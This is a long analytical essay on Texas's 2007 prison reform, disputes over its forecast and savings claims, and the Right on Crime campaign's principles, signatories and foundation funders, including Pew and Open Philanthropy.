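Probation improved less. The number of probation revocations rose 3.5 percent, from 23,214 to 24,028, but the rate fell from 14.7 to 14.2 percent because more people were on probation. The CSG Justice Center, whose table gives these figures, reported a 4 percent fall in revocations.

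It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the new programs, because many of them had barely started. Of the 4,500 beds in the main residential programs, just under 2,500 were open by January 2009. Few contractors had bid to run the transitional centers, partly because they could not find enough certified counselors. Some programs also met local opposition. Amarillo opposed a treatment center in a light-industrial zone, and leaders in El Paso blocked the expansion of a halfway house. Even in Austin, which had a reputation for accepting alternatives to prison, the probation department gave up on expanding a counseling center after neighborhood leaders protested.

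The timing of the changes helps separate some of the causes. Texas's new two-year budget began with the fiscal year in September 2007. About three-quarters of the rise in parole approvals had come in the fiscal year before that. Parole revocations hardly changed in that earlier year, then fell by 24 percent in the first year of the new budget, which fits the reform well. But at Fabelo's rate, the 309 new lockup beds would have diverted only about 830 people a year, and revocations fell by about 2,350. Much of the decline probably came from parole officials using lesser penalties and existing facilities more often, which the CSG analysts also noted.

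Fabelo gave state officials another favorable report in March 2011. Texas had 155,022 prisoners in 2010, about 7,300 fewer than the 2007 forecast, and its parole revocation rate was the lowest of the decade. The crime rate had fallen 1 percent since 2007. The CSG Justice Center was assessing a policy it had helped to design, so its conclusions should be treated with some caution, though it acknowledged in its 2009 assessment that Texas had not paid for adequate research on whether the programs worked.

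By 2011 money was tight, and both houses of the legislature were considering prison closures. The House budget bill would have taken about 4,260 prison beds out of use, and the Senate bill about 2,860. Both would have closed the Central Unit and ended some private contracts. Admirers of the reform later cited closures as one of its successes, but these bills would also have cut treatment and diversion, by about $162 million in the House and $67 million in the Senate. Similar cuts had preceded the overcrowding of 2007. Fabelo warned that the state would lose prison beds while increasing the demand for them, and could be short by 5,000 to 9,000 beds in 2013.

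### The claims of $2 billion and 24 percent

The campaign's claims grew over time. In testimony to a U.S. House committee, Levin (2015) said that since the 2007 shift Texas's incarceration rate had fallen by more than 12 percent and its crime rate by more than 24 percent. He added that taxpayers had avoided more than $2 billion in spending on new prisons.

Five years earlier, in his Texas Public Policy Foundation paper, Levin had shown how he calculated the $2 billion. Building the 17,332 beds in the Budget Board's forecast would cost $1.13 billion, at $65,000 each. Running them for five years at $47.50 per bed per day would cost another $1.50 billion, for a total of $2.63 billion.

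This calculation assumes that all the beds would have been in use for five years, although the shortage was not forecast to reach 17,332 until 2012. Using the forecast shortage for each year from 2008 to 2012 reduces the operating cost to about $1 billion and the total to about $2.1 billion. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the treatment programs. More important, the prison agency had asked for only 4,080 beds, not 17,332, which is why the CSG Justice Center's own figure for the first two years was at most $444 million. The rest of the $2 billion depends on what later legislatures would have built.

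Other organizations used different totals. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Public Safety in Texas* put the prison spending averted at more than $3 billion. None of these totals was money Texas had in hand. UT News' *Setting the Record Straight on Texas Prison Reform* (2015) says that avoiding an expense "is almost always confused as saving money". The prison agency still asked for $6.85 billion for 2010 and 2011, about $1 billion more than in the previous two years.

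The fall in Texas's crime rate is hard to credit to the reform because it began in the mid-1990s, as it did in much of the country. Levin's 2010 paper reported a decline of 10.8 percent between 2004 and 2008, when many of the new beds had yet to open. The reform may have reduced crime later, once the programs were running, but showing that would require comparing Texas with comparable states that had not adopted similar reforms, which Levin's testimony did not do.

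The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that Texas declined to build the prisons and crime continued to fall. Dunklee and Larsen, who are critical of the reform, cite a 2014 Pew analysis in which the states that reduced incarceration most also had the largest declines in crime. That would have reassured a legislator who feared that fewer prisons meant more crime, though it does not prove that releasing prisoners reduces crime.

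Texas's incarceration rate, the number of prisoners relative to population, also fell. But the state's population grew by 20 percent between 2000 and 2010, so the rate could fall while the number of prisoners stayed roughly the same.

### The disputed forecast

The $2 billion figure and the claim that Texas averted 14,000 prisoners both rest on the 2007 forecast. Austin, Cadora and colleagues (2013) argue in *Ending Mass Incarceration* that the forecast was wrong. They write that the Budget Board assumed prison admissions would keep rising, although crime and arrests were falling, and that it assumed too low a parole rate because it did not account for the parole board's new guidelines. If the Board had corrected both assumptions, they argue, it would have forecast no growth even without the reform.

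The reformers' own figures give some support for this. The parole board had already raised its approval rate before the new budget began. Levin noted in his paper that direct sentences to prison "unexpectedly fell" in the 2009 fiscal year, from 23,393 to 21,996, although the Board had predicted increases of 5.3 percent a year.

The CSG analysts explained the parole figures differently. Prisoners granted parole on condition of completing treatment could not leave until a treatment place opened, so adding places led to more and faster releases. This is plausible for the period after the programs opened, but it cannot explain the earlier rise in approvals. The drop in parole revocations remains the stronger evidence for the reform.

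Even if the forecast was wrong, the 2007 decision would still have had value. The prison agency was planning to build based on that forecast, and if the legislature had trusted it, Texas could have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on prisons it did not need. In that case, Madden and Whitmire would deserve credit for preventing unnecessary construction, but not for keeping 14,000 people out of prison.

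### What critics wanted from justice reinvestment

Texas followed an approach called justice reinvestment, in which analysts identify why a state's prison population is growing and legislators spend part of what that growth would have cost on alternatives to prison. Left-leaning advocates at the Open Society Institute proposed the idea in the early 2000s as a way to move money from prisons to schools, health care and housing in the neighborhoods that most prisoners came from.

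Some of the people who developed the idea later criticized it. A former director of an Open Society prison program and James Austin, whose research institute had helped turn the idea into state projects, helped write *Ending Mass Incarceration*. The paper criticized states for spending the money on probation, parole and police instead of on neighborhoods. Texas fits that description. The CSG analysts found that ten of Houston's 88 neighborhoods accounted for almost $100 million a year in prison costs, but the neighborhood investment they reported was $4.3 million for a program that sent nurses to low-income mothers across the state.

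Austin and colleagues also objected that the projects aimed to slow the growth of prisons rather than shrink them, and warned of "institutionalizing mass incarceration at current levels." In the eight states that had passed such laws before 2009, the combined prison population had not declined by 2011, while in the other states it had begun to fall slightly. They acknowledged that the comparison might be unfair, because the eight states may have already been facing faster growth. They preferred to shorten sentences, including those for violent crimes. That would reduce prison populations much further, but few Republican legislators were likely to vote for it.

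Compromise could also displace more ambitious plans. In West Virginia, a coalition of advocates supported a 2012 bill to reclassify some drug crimes and release more defendants before trial. The bill passed the state Senate unanimously but stalled in the House. When the justice reinvestment team arrived later that year, it proposed a milder package without those provisions. The team projected that the state's prison population would be about the same in 2018 as in 2012.

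Austin and colleagues, quoted by Dunklee and Larsen, wrote that any progress in a state as punitive as Texas was an accomplishment, but that the program "must be viewed as a failure" when judged by prison populations and costs. Dagan and Teles accept that the approach has limits but consider it a substantial improvement on what states were doing before.

### Texas compared with other states

Marie Gottschalk, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in a 2019 essay for The Baffler that Texas had failed to confront mass incarceration. A law blog reprinted part of the essay in *A critical perspective on the Lone Star State's experiences with criminal justice* (2019) and said she showed how little had changed in a state that gets a lot of credit for reform. The Prison Legal News article makes the same case in more detail, with figures up to 2020.

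By the state's count, Texas's prison population fell about 7 percent, from 152,661 in 2007 to 142,619 in 2019. Prison Legal News put the decline at 3 percent, from about 233,000 to 225,500, after adding people in county jails and using the broader federal definition of a state prisoner. State prison populations fell by an average of 8 percent between 2007 and 2018. New York's fell by 21 percent and California's by nearly 25 percent.

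Texas's combined prison and jail incarceration rate fell from about 900 to 750 per 100,000 residents between 2007 and 2018. But it was already declining before the reform, from about 1,000 in the late 1990s. Texas had the sixth-highest rate in the country in 2007 and was tied for seventh in 2018. In 2013, Black Texans made up about 12 percent of the state's population and 35 percent of its prisoners.

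The pandemic reduced the state prison population far more than the reform had. The population fell by 21,000 between March and September 2020, as courts slowed and sentenced people waited in county jails. It began rising again in October.

The legislature did little to build on the 2007 package. It created hundreds of new crimes in the following years. It had already increased penalties for sex offenses in the session that funded the treatment programs. Bills to reduce penalties for small amounts of drugs repeatedly failed. In 2019 Whitmire himself opposed a House bill to reduce marijuana penalties, and it died in the Senate.

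Texas was therefore a weak example of how to reduce a prison population, but a better one for a conservative legislator who needed to know whether a Republican state could turn down new prisons without a rise in crime or a voter revolt. Many supporters of the campaign failed to distinguish between the two, and critics had good reason to object.

### Who deserves the credit

Levin told Congress that TPPF's research, data analysis and testimony "helped shape" the 2007 decision. That is fair if "helped" means only that TPPF contributed. TPPF had employed him for two years by then, and Madden had wanted advice from the right as well as the left when he revised the probation bill. But Dagan and Teles credit the analysis behind the reform to the CSG Justice Center, and the groundwork of 2003 to Henson's circle and Allen. Craddick told Madden not to build new prisons before Levin could have had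 much influence. Madden and Whitmire then put the package together and persuaded their colleagues to pass it.

TPPF sometimes went further than the legislature. In 2011 it joined the Texas Association of Business in recommending mandatory probation and treatment for low-level drug possession. The Senate had passed such a bill in 2007, when the Budget Board estimated it would save more than $500 million over five years, but it had not become law.

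Levin's larger contribution came after the vote. The CSG analysts were nonpartisan and Henson came from the ACLU, so neither could easily tell Republicans in other states that the reform was conservative. Levin could make that case because he worked at the Texas Public Policy Foundation, where Dunn's gift had put him before the decision. Madden, an elected official, made the same case to legislators from South Carolina to North Dakota, and Pew organized and paid for many of his appearances.

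## The launch of December 2010 and the Statement of Principles

Levin and his colleagues at TPPF planned a national campaign in the summer of 2010, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Marc Levin*, a short biography. Right on Crime's website was running before the December launch, so reporters who came already had something to read. *Sam Brownback Prepares to Take the Reins in Kansas*, an archived page from the site, lists posts from early November on prison building in Kentucky and crime statistics in New York, along with a video of Grover Norquist making the conservative case for reform.

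The Statement of Principles was also finished by then, so Dagan and Teles are wrong to date it to 2012 in their introduction. Doug Wilson (2011), in *Right on Crime Smart on Crime*, presented the statement's six principles and 35 of its signatories to a Colorado state commission in March 2011.

### The roundtable and the broadcasts

On December 1, Right on Crime (2010) announced a roundtable with Norquist, Pat Nolan and Levin, and referred reporters to Michael Dubke at an outside public relations firm. David Keene and Brooke Rollins, TPPF's president, had joined the roundtable by the time it met at noon on Wednesday, December 15, at the offices of Americans for Tax Reform. Right on Crime counted about 45 members of the media in attendance and 38 people listening by telephone.

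The event was in Washington, where Norquist and Keene worked, and a national campaign needed them more than it needed a Texas audience. A reader of Grits for Breakfast still found the location interesting for "a Texas outfit." Rollins and Levin held a separate Texas launch in February 2011, a conference call for the state's media with Jerry Madden and with Bill Hammond of the Texas Association of Business, as Right on Crime reported that day.

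The five convenors' arguments differed. In American Thinker's *Right on Crime* (2011), Norquist calls criminal justice one of the few legitimate functions of government and says conservatives therefore ought to get it right. He admits that conservatives had not looked at prisons with the "jaundiced eye" they turned on other programs. Nolan asks what private company would survive a 50 percent failure rate, counting released prisoners who reoffend as failures. Keene told reporters at the launch that one question should decide every prison policy: "does it make the public safer or not?"

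Christopher Bedford, who wrote the article, noticed that Keene was echoing the Sharon Statement, the 1960 founding document of Young Americans for Freedom. Older conservatives would have recognized the echo. Bedford was not a neutral reporter, since he edited Richard Viguerie's website and Viguerie had signed Right on Crime's Statement of Principles.

Rollins and Levin cited Texas's record. According to Prison Fellowship International, Rollins told reporters that the state had saved billions while its crime rate fell 9 percent. Levin added that probationers paid victims far more in restitution than prisoners did. He reportedly also said that Texas's crime rate was the lowest since 1993, but two months later he wrote in Townhall (2011) that it was the lowest since 1973. The 1993 date may be a reporter's mistake.

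That day Nolan appeared on the Christian Broadcasting Network, Norquist on Fox Business and Edwin Meese on Hugh Hewitt's radio show. Each spoke to an audience that had reason to trust him. Levin spent the following week on talk radio, including stations in Houston, San Antonio, Dallas, Baltimore and Fresno.

Right on Crime also published a list of 25 outlets as examples of "extensive favorable media coverage". The list included The Atlantic and The American Spectator, but also several blogs and Families Against Mandatory Minimums, an advocacy group that already agreed with the campaign. One of the blogs, Windypundit, had been openly doubtful. The launch got the attention of the conservative press and people who followed criminal justice, but the list is poor evidence that it reached many others.

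### The six principles

Right on Crime's *Statement of Principles* is about a page long. The signatories identify themselves as "members of the nation's conservative movement" who support limited government, individual liberty, personal responsibility and free enterprise. They call public safety a core responsibility of government. They argue that conservatives want every public service to produce the best results at the lowest cost, but have applied this standard less strictly to criminal justice. They add that corrections has become the fastest-growing part of state budgets after Medicaid, and conclude that people who are tough on crime should also be tough on criminal justice spending.

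The first, mild criticism of prisons comes only after this. The signatories accept that prisons are needed for dangerous offenders and career criminals, but say prison is the wrong response to some other offenders and can make low-risk ones more dangerous. By that point a conservative reader has already agreed to several familiar propositions and needs little more than consistency to accept the conclusion.

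Six principles follow. The table paraphrases them and gives examples of policies that each would support.

| Principle | Conservative premise | Policies it permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge the system by public safety, crime, reoffending, restitution and cost | Government programs must answer for their results | Published reoffending rates, performance targets for prison agencies |
| 2. Treat victims, the public and taxpayers as the system's main "consumers" | Government should serve the people who pay for it | More restitution, sentences based on the risk of reoffending |
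| 3. Emphasize work, responsibility, restitution and treatment, in prison and outside it | People are responsible for their own conduct | Drug treatment, prison jobs, closer supervision on probation |
| 4. Use families, charities and religious groups to reform offenders who are open to it | Private institutions can do what government does badly | Prison ministries, mentoring for released prisoners |
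| 5. Give offenders and corrections agencies incentives to do better | People respond to incentives | Time off for good conduct, payments to counties that send fewer probationers to prison |
| 6. Reserve criminal law for blameworthy or dangerous conduct | Government should not restrict economic freedom | Repeal of criminal penalties for minor regulatory violations |

The Statement of Principles makes its most original argument in the fifth principle, which describes corrections as "a system that grows when it fails". When people released from prison soon commit new crimes, they come back, and the agency can ask for a larger budget. The campaign's website gave examples of states that rewarded good results instead, and Wilson copied them onto his slides. Arizona gave probation departments a share of the money the state saved when they sent fewer people to prison, as long as their probationers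 were not convicted of more new crimes. Colorado let inmates earn up to two days of credit a month for exemplary behavior.

The second principle is harder to apply because it sets three priorities for judges and legislators that can conflict: the victim's idea of justice, public safety and the offender's future risk. A victim may want a long sentence for someone who is unlikely to offend again, for example, and the signatories do not say which priority should prevail. Levin's point about restitution helped the campaign avoid this problem, because restitution gave victims a financial reason to prefer probation.

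The sixth principle reflects Meese's older complaint about the reach of federal criminal law. It has little to do with most people in state prisons, who are not there for breaking business regulations, but it gave businesses a stake in a campaign that was otherwise about crimes unrelated to business.

### What the Statement leaves out

The Statement of Principles does not call for shorter sentences or mention mandatory minimums, the death penalty, marijuana or Texas. It sets no target for the prison population and does not directly call for reducing it. It also does not mention race, which was many liberal reformers' main reason for objecting to mass incarceration. A former drug czar and a longtime critic of mandatory sentences could therefore both sign it without accepting each other's views.

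The Statement also omits money, which is more awkward for a campaign about spending. A conservative could sign it without learning that the first step might be for the legislature to appropriate more money, as it had been in Texas.

Libertarians noticed other gaps. In *Conservatives Rethink 'Tough on Crime'*, written within days of the launch, Radley Balko welcomed the campaign but complained that it mostly ignored individual rights. The campaign favored drug courts, which order supervised treatment, but Balko thought conservatives should at least be able to support decriminalizing marijuana. He also wanted more checks on police and prosecutors, who in his view respond to self-interest like other government employees. Conservatives readily believed this of teachers and regulators. Windypundit (2010) asked why the campaign's aims did not include protecting innocent people from punishment or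 punishing officials who broke the law.

The blogger at Windypundit had not yet read the whole website and allowed that these aims might be on it. The site did go well beyond the Statement. It had pages on substance abuse and on laws that make too many things crimes, and it quoted Meese saying that mandatory minimum sentences for drug offenders deserved another look. By March 2011 it discussed 22 states. It praised Colorado measures including one that favored treatment for low-level drug possession while raising penalties for selling drugs to minors. The campaign could publish these more specific positions without asking the signatories to endorse each one. Balko thought it unfair to fault a week-old project for what it had not covered, and described his objections as suggestions.

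The Statement's principles were vague enough to sign easily, but that made it hard to test whether a reform followed them. By September 2011 Right on Crime claimed that ten states had enacted reforms "aligned with" the Statement that year, according to Conservative Daily News' *Jeb Bush Signs Right On Crime Statement of Principles*. The examples included prison closures in Colorado and Texas, new juvenile justice laws in Florida and parole reforms in Alabama. Almost any change that saved money or expanded supervision would have qualified, even if its sponsors had never heard of the campaign.

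### The first signatories

In the comments under the Grits for Breakfast post about the launch, one reader objected that lower taxes should not come at the expense of public safety. Scott Henson, who writes the blog, replied that Ronald Reagan would have disagreed. That drew the response, "An ACLU guy using Ronald Reagan to make a point!" Henson had left the ACLU years before, and his argument was close to Norquist's, but it was taken as a joke because it came from him. The signatories were there to make the same argument without that reaction.

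Gingrich, Meese, William Bennett and "more than a dozen" others had joined by the launch, according to Levin's Townhall column. Wilson's slides from three months later list 35 people. The groups in the table below are approximate, since several people could fit in more than one.

| Part of the movement | Number | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| State think tanks | 14 | Brooke Rollins (Texas), Kelly McCutchen (Georgia), John Hood (North Carolina) |
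| Religious conservatives | 6 | Charles Colson, Tony Perkins, Penny Nance of Concerned Women for America |
| Former justice and drug officials | 5 | Edwin Meese, William Bennett, Asa Hutchinson |
| Movement leaders and activists | 4 | Newt Gingrich, David Keene, Richard Viguerie |
| Scholars and policy analysts | 3 | John DiIulio, George Kelling |
| Opponents of taxes and spending | 2 | Grover Norquist, Bob Williams of State Budget Solutions |
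| Networks of state legislators | 1 | Ronald Scheberle of ALEC |

The former officials were the campaign's best defense against the charge of being soft on crime. Hutchinson had run the Drug Enforcement Administration. Balko reminded his readers that Bennett, as drug czar, had called beheading drug dealers "morally plausible". Kelling, a criminologist, helped originate the "broken windows" theory, which holds that police should act against minor disorder before it leads to serious crime. Balko had praised the campaign for moving away from that kind of policing, so Kelling's signature shows how much disagreement the Statement could accommodate.

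Religious conservatives could already argue for redemption, and opponents of spending could argue for lower budgets. Washington Monthly's *The Conservative War on Prisons* (2012) describes libertarians and religious conservatives as the movement's two rising wings, each with its own reasons to challenge the old view of crime. Cato Institute staff had attended Nolan's lunches, but nobody on Wilson's list came from Cato. A libertarian's name would probably have done little to reassure a worried Republican.

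The largest group, from 14 think tanks, was also the least famous. Few people outside Nebraska knew the Platte Institute, but states hold most American prisoners, and a legislator in Lincoln might know its director personally. The think tanks gave the campaign potential local advocates in states from New Mexico to Pennsylvania.

None of the 35 represented a victims' organization, and none was a serving police chief or prosecutor. These were the groups most likely to oppose reform in a legislature. A critic could fairly point out that the campaign, whose slogan mentioned prioritizing victims, had claimed to speak for them without any of their organizations on its list.

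### What signing involved

Signatories allowed Right on Crime to print their names under the Statement, which contains no promise to vote for a bill, give money or speak in public. Some did much more. On the day after the launch, Meese spoke in favor of changing the rules of the House of Representatives to send every bill with criminal penalties to the Judiciary Committee, an idea that Nolan's lunch guests had discussed years earlier. The head of a defense lawyers' association and the ACLU staff member who had attended the launch spoke alongside him. Hutchinson appeared on television for the campaign and testified on its behalf before the Canadian parliament, according to Right on Crime.

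Signatories mainly risked their reputations. They were joining a cause that many conservatives associated with the ACLU, and they might have to defend that choice if a released prisoner committed a terrible crime. Leaders such as Perkins and Nance, whose groups relied on small donations, also risked losing donors. Prison Fellowship's fundraisers had had the same worry during the campaign against prison rape.

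The Statement's design reduced these risks. It proposed no particular release of prisoners, so a later crime would be hard to blame on it, and anyone attacked for signing could point to Meese or Gingrich. Because signing carried so little risk, outsiders may not be able to infer much from a signature about how strongly the signer believed in the cause. But legislators did not need to know how strongly signers believed in it. Balko hoped the "big names" would provide cover for Republicans to consider unorthodox positions, and famous signers could do that even if they gave prisons no further thought.

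Signatories could not control who used their names. Wilson was Colorado's state public defender, so a conservative legislator might have discounted his views on punishment. He presented Right on Crime beside a Democratic effort called Smart on Crime, told the commission that the two shared some ideas, and argued that the conservative campaign fitted the commission's legal mandate. He used the signatories' credibility well, though the slides do not show whether he changed any commissioner's mind.

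Liberal reformers elsewhere were more careful. The Phoenix article *Strange Bedfellows*, published a month after the launch, described them as hopeful about the campaign but skeptical of what the conservatives were "really up to". "We're optimistic," said Jennifer Bellamy, the ACLU's criminal justice lobbyist, "but we're also realists." Julie Stewart of Families Against Mandatory Minimums had fewer reservations. She said these conservatives mainly saw the system as a bloated government program, and that she agreed with them.

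### Why sitting governors did not sign

Right on Crime reportedly does not accept new signatories who hold or seek public office. The campaign's choices are consistent with this, but no such rule appears on its Statement page or in its announcements of new names, so it may be an informal practice.

Rick Perry is the clearest case. He was governor of Texas when the campaign began, he had signed the 2007 reforms, and the website quoted him in support of rehabilitation, so he would have been an obvious person to ask for a signature. But he joined only in 2015, after leaving office, as Right on Crime announced at the time. Madden helped launch the campaign in Texas while he was a state representative, but he was not among the 35 signatories on Wilson's slides a month later. A handout that Right on Crime printed after 2012 includes him as a former committee chairman. Jeb Bush also signed as a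 former governor, in 2011.

Signatories who later ran for office stayed on the list. Gingrich sought the presidency in 2012. When Hutchinson won the governorship of Arkansas in 2014, Right on Crime congratulated him as a signatory, and it still named him among its supporters the following spring. (It gave the date of his signature as 2013, although Wilson's slides and an article by Nolan both put it no later than early 2011.) The current list marks him as a "signatory emeritus", a title he shares with John McCollister of the Platte Institute, who later served in Nebraska's legislature. Taking office seems to have changed their status, but Right on Crime does not explain the title.

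There are good reasons for such a practice. American tax law forbids charities like TPPF to support candidates, and a list with candidates on it could look like an endorsement. Politicians can also damage a cause by voting against it or by losing an election over it, and a governor who signed might feel obliged to withdraw after a notorious crime. Norquist's tax pledge exists to bind officeholders, whereas the Statement was meant to influence the people whose approval those officeholders wanted.

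The practice did the campaign little harm. The ACLU's account of the launch quotes both Perry and Sam Brownback, then governor-elect of Kansas, in favor of rehabilitation, so the campaign could benefit from their support without their signatures.

### TPPF as the host institution

TPPF ran the campaign, and Nolan found most of the well-known signatories, according to Dagan and Teles. He called the group that met at his lunches the Conservative Working Group. In an article for Prison Fellowship in early 2011, he wrote that TPPF's plan was "an answered prayer" because it gave the group's members a framework for speaking out together.

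Nolan's group had prominent members but no suitable organization to host a public campaign. A campaign based at Prison Fellowship would have looked like a ministry project, and both the ministry's founder and its chief lobbyist had been to prison. TPPF could present the same views as a matter of good government, and being in Texas helped because few people thought of the state as lenient. The partnership also helped TPPF, a state think tank whose president and crime analyst would have found it much harder to bring together Meese, Gingrich and Colson without Nolan.

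TPPF also had Levin and his colleagues to continue the work after the launch. In September 2011 TPPF and Right on Crime released two more reports on Texas corrections, one on adults and one on juveniles, according to a press release in Grits for Breakfast's *Conservatives praise 'Texas model' on criminal justice reform* (2011). A new organization would have had to raise money and hire analysts before publishing anything.

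TPPF's place in the State Policy Network probably mattered as much. By March 2011 the list included people from 13 similar think tanks in other states. These think tanks could adapt the campaign to their own states without creating new organizations. A governor who would resent advice from Austin might listen to a think tank in his own state that had supported his tax cuts.

TPPF's main evidence was its own state's experience, so the campaign depended on Texas figures, some of which did not hold up under scrutiny. American Thinker, for example, repeated the claim that Texas had saved $2 billion. Anyone who looked closely at the figures had a reason to distrust the whole campaign, even where its general argument was sound.

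TPPF's free-market commitments also made some positions easier for Right on Crime to take than others. TPPF could recommend treatment as a cheaper alternative to prison, but moving the savings into schools and housing in poor neighborhoods, as the inventors of justice reinvestment had wanted, would have been hard to reconcile with its case for smaller government. TPPF also had positions on taxes, education and lawsuits to defend, and its criminal justice staff worked for an institution that needed to keep conservatives' trust on all of them.

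## Outside funders, new signatories and staff, 2011 to 2019

Foundations with no conservative loyalties paid for part of Right on Crime's work. The Pew Charitable Trusts was probably the most important. Its criminal justice program, the Public Safety Performance Project, gave money to TPPF, Prison Fellowship and the American Conservative Union Foundation, the campaign's three partners, according to Open Philanthropy (2014), a funder that reviewed the program before supporting it. Pew also backed business leaders, crime victims and law enforcement officials who wanted reform, including some from groups missing from the campaign's first list of signatories.

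### What the foundations paid for

Pew did not publish the program's budget, and the size of its grants to the three partners is unclear. Dagan and Teles report that Pew paid for both Nolan's and Levin's advocacy. In the late 2000s, before the campaign had a name, the Public Welfare Foundation, which they call avowedly liberal, made grants to TPPF and to Justice Fellowship, the policy arm of Prison Fellowship.

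The Public Welfare Foundation was still supporting TPPF a decade later. Its *Grants* lists two one-year awards of $150,000 each, in 2019 and 2020, to build support for reform among conservative audiences. The 2020 listing mentions Right on Crime. The conservative campaign was a modest part of the foundation's spending in Texas. In 2018 the foundation had given the Texas Criminal Justice Coalition, a reform group also based in Austin, $620,000 over two years, about twice as much a year.

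In 2016 the MacArthur Foundation gave the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, $500,000 over two years to work with Right on Crime on the overuse of jails, which mostly hold people awaiting trial or serving short sentences. R Street was to make the conservative case in articles, podcasts, radio appearances and conference talks, according to MacArthur's *R Street Institute*. The grant was part of MacArthur's Safety and Justice Challenge, a program to reduce jail populations, whose website lists Right on Crime as a "strategic ally". MacArthur renewed its support for R Street in 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2025, for a total of just over $3 million, but only the first grant description mentions Right on Crime. It is unclear how much of the money, if any, went to TPPF.

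These foundations added to work that conservatives had already begun. Tim Dunn's gift had paid for TPPF's criminal justice post, and Justice Fellowship and ALEC had both taken up reform before Pew supported them. But few conservative donors were interested. One exception was B. Wayne Hughes, a California billionaire whom Colson had impressed at a meeting in the Reagan Library. Hughes financed a successful campaign to soften his state's "three strikes" law.

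TPPF had many conservative and corporate donors for its other work. Koch Industries gave it $159,834 in 2010, according to *Revealed the Corporations and Billionaires that Fund the Texas Public Policy Foundation*, an article about a donor list that became public by accident. The Energy and Policy Institute, an advocacy group critical of TPPF, reports a further $612,250 from the Charles Koch Foundation in 2016. Neither figure is evidence of support for Right on Crime, since TPPF also worked on energy, taxes and education. Grantable's *Texas Public Policy Foundation*, a page compiled from tax filings, does list a later grant for Right on Crime, $100,000 in project support from the Just Trust for Education in 2024.

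### Why the funders stayed in the background

The foundations mostly let conservatives make the argument in their own way. Seema Gajwani, who ran the Public Welfare Foundation's criminal justice program, said that TPPF and Prison Fellowship "use different words, which is what we want them to do." They might argue from cost or accountability where her usual grantees would not, but she had never found either group saying anything that contradicted the goal they shared with her.

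Conservatives could also approach people who would not have listened to a liberal. In 2010 the Constitution Project, a civil liberties group founded by the liberal activist Virginia Sloan, wrote to Republican candidates for governor, advising them to avoid tough-on-crime rhetoric and offering technical help. Nolan and Keene endorsed the letter. Sloan said her conservative partners "could open doors that liberals couldn't open".

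Dagan and Teles write that the funders did not hide their support for conservative groups, but "did not trumpet it either." Pew and its partners did not need public credit to raise money, so they could let conservatives take the credit, which made the reforms look authentically conservative. Publicity could also have made people suspect that the other side had bought these conservatives, since foundations from the center and left were in fact funding them.

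The best evidence against that suspicion is that Nolan had been working on prisons since 1996 and Levin since 2005, and the foundations chose them because they already held these views. The money may still have affected which reforms they promoted. Pew hired a conservative pollster to test messages before it settled on the term "reinvestment", and it presented the idea as a way to measure performance and hold agencies accountable, as conservatives already wanted to do with schools. Pew and the Council of State Governments also supplied the policy options and data analysis. Dagan and Teles say the funders left both framing and agenda-setting largely to conservatives. That seems right about the speeches and articles, but less so about the contents of the bills.

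By 2017 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic company of Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, had announced its support for Nolan's center at the American Conservative Union Foundation. It praised the center for "mobilizing public support for reforms based on conservative principles," according to *Chan Zuckerberg Initiative adds conservative group as partner on criminal justice reform* (2017), an article for which the conservative news site TheBlaze interviewed Nolan.

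### Open Philanthropy's $3 million for Pew

Open Philanthropy described its role in unusual detail. The foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell created it together. It now operates as Coefficient Giving and is a major funder of work on AI risk, and that funding has made its grantees a target for opponents of AI regulation.

It chose criminal justice partly because of timing. Coefficient Giving's *Criminal Justice Reform* explains that strained budgets, falling crime and new conservative interest in a progressive cause may have created a "unique moment" that would not last. In July 2014 Good Ventures committed $3 million over two years to Pew's program. Karnofsky (2014) writes in *Partnership with The Pew Charitable Trusts* that another motive was to learn how an experienced organization changed laws, since his staff had made very few grants and none in policy.

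The partnership limited what Open Philanthropy could publish about the project. Pew would review public updates, and because the reviews would take both sides a long time, Open Philanthropy agreed to write fewer updates. Karnofsky acknowledged that being open about policy work could make it less effective.

While investigating Pew, the staff asked policy generalists, criminal justice specialists and policymakers about the field, and Right on Crime came up as "a particularly influential organization". This is useful evidence about its reputation, but some of these people had worked on reforms with Pew, which was paying the campaign's partners.

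Pew's work in a state usually took about a year. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with the Pew Public Safety Performance Project (PSPP)* (2015) gives the schedule:

1. In late spring or early summer, Pew reached a written agreement with the state's leaders, who announced the project publicly.
2. In late summer and early fall, its analysts studied the state's prison data and laws, and told policymakers what other states had tried.
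3. In late fall or early winter, the policymakers agreed on recommendations, which became a draft bill.
4. In late winter and spring, Pew helped them explain the bill to legislators and the public.

Utah completed the process in March 2015. A few weeks earlier, Pew's staff had said the state's bill would make possession of any drug a misdemeanor and limit how long parole violators could spend back in prison, starting with 30 days for a first violation. The bill passed 23 to 0 in one chamber and 67 to 2 in the other. Texas had repeatedly rejected smaller changes to its drug laws.

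Norquist and Gingrich, two of the best-known signatories, spoke at a national meeting that Pew hosted in November 2014 with the Council of State Governments and the federal Bureau of Justice Assistance. More than 400 people attended, including 322 officials from 35 states.

### The estimate of $29 per prison year

Before making the grant, Open Philanthropy estimated how much Pew and the federal government had spent for each year of imprisonment they had prevented. Open Philanthropy's *May 2017 Update on Grant to Pew Charitable Trusts* (2017) repeats the calculation:

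- Pew and the Bureau of Justice Assistance had spent at most $25 million on helping states since 2006.
- Twenty-seven states had passed 29 reforms with this help by the end of 2013. Together they held 780,000 prisoners in 2010.
- Forecasts for the reforms predicted prison populations about 11 percent lower, on average, than they would otherwise have been. Eleven percent of 780,000 is 85,800 fewer prisoners at any one time.
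- If the effect lasted ten years, the states would avoid 858,000 person-years of imprisonment.
- $25 million divided by 858,000 is about $29.

Pew estimated that keeping someone in prison for a year cost a state almost $29,000, so on these figures the reforms prevented imprisonment for a thousandth of what it cost. The calculation assumes that the forecasts were accurate and that no state would have acted without Pew. Open Philanthropy called it extremely rough and used it only to check whether the grant could plausibly compete with GiveWell's recommended charities.

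The 2014 review contains good reasons to doubt both assumptions. Most of the benefit was prison growth that the states were supposed to have avoided. The forecasts had prison populations rising 11 percent over five years without reform and falling 1.7 percent with it. Actual populations after the reforms roughly matched the second forecast, but nobody could check the first. The Texas forecast of 2007 had the same problem.

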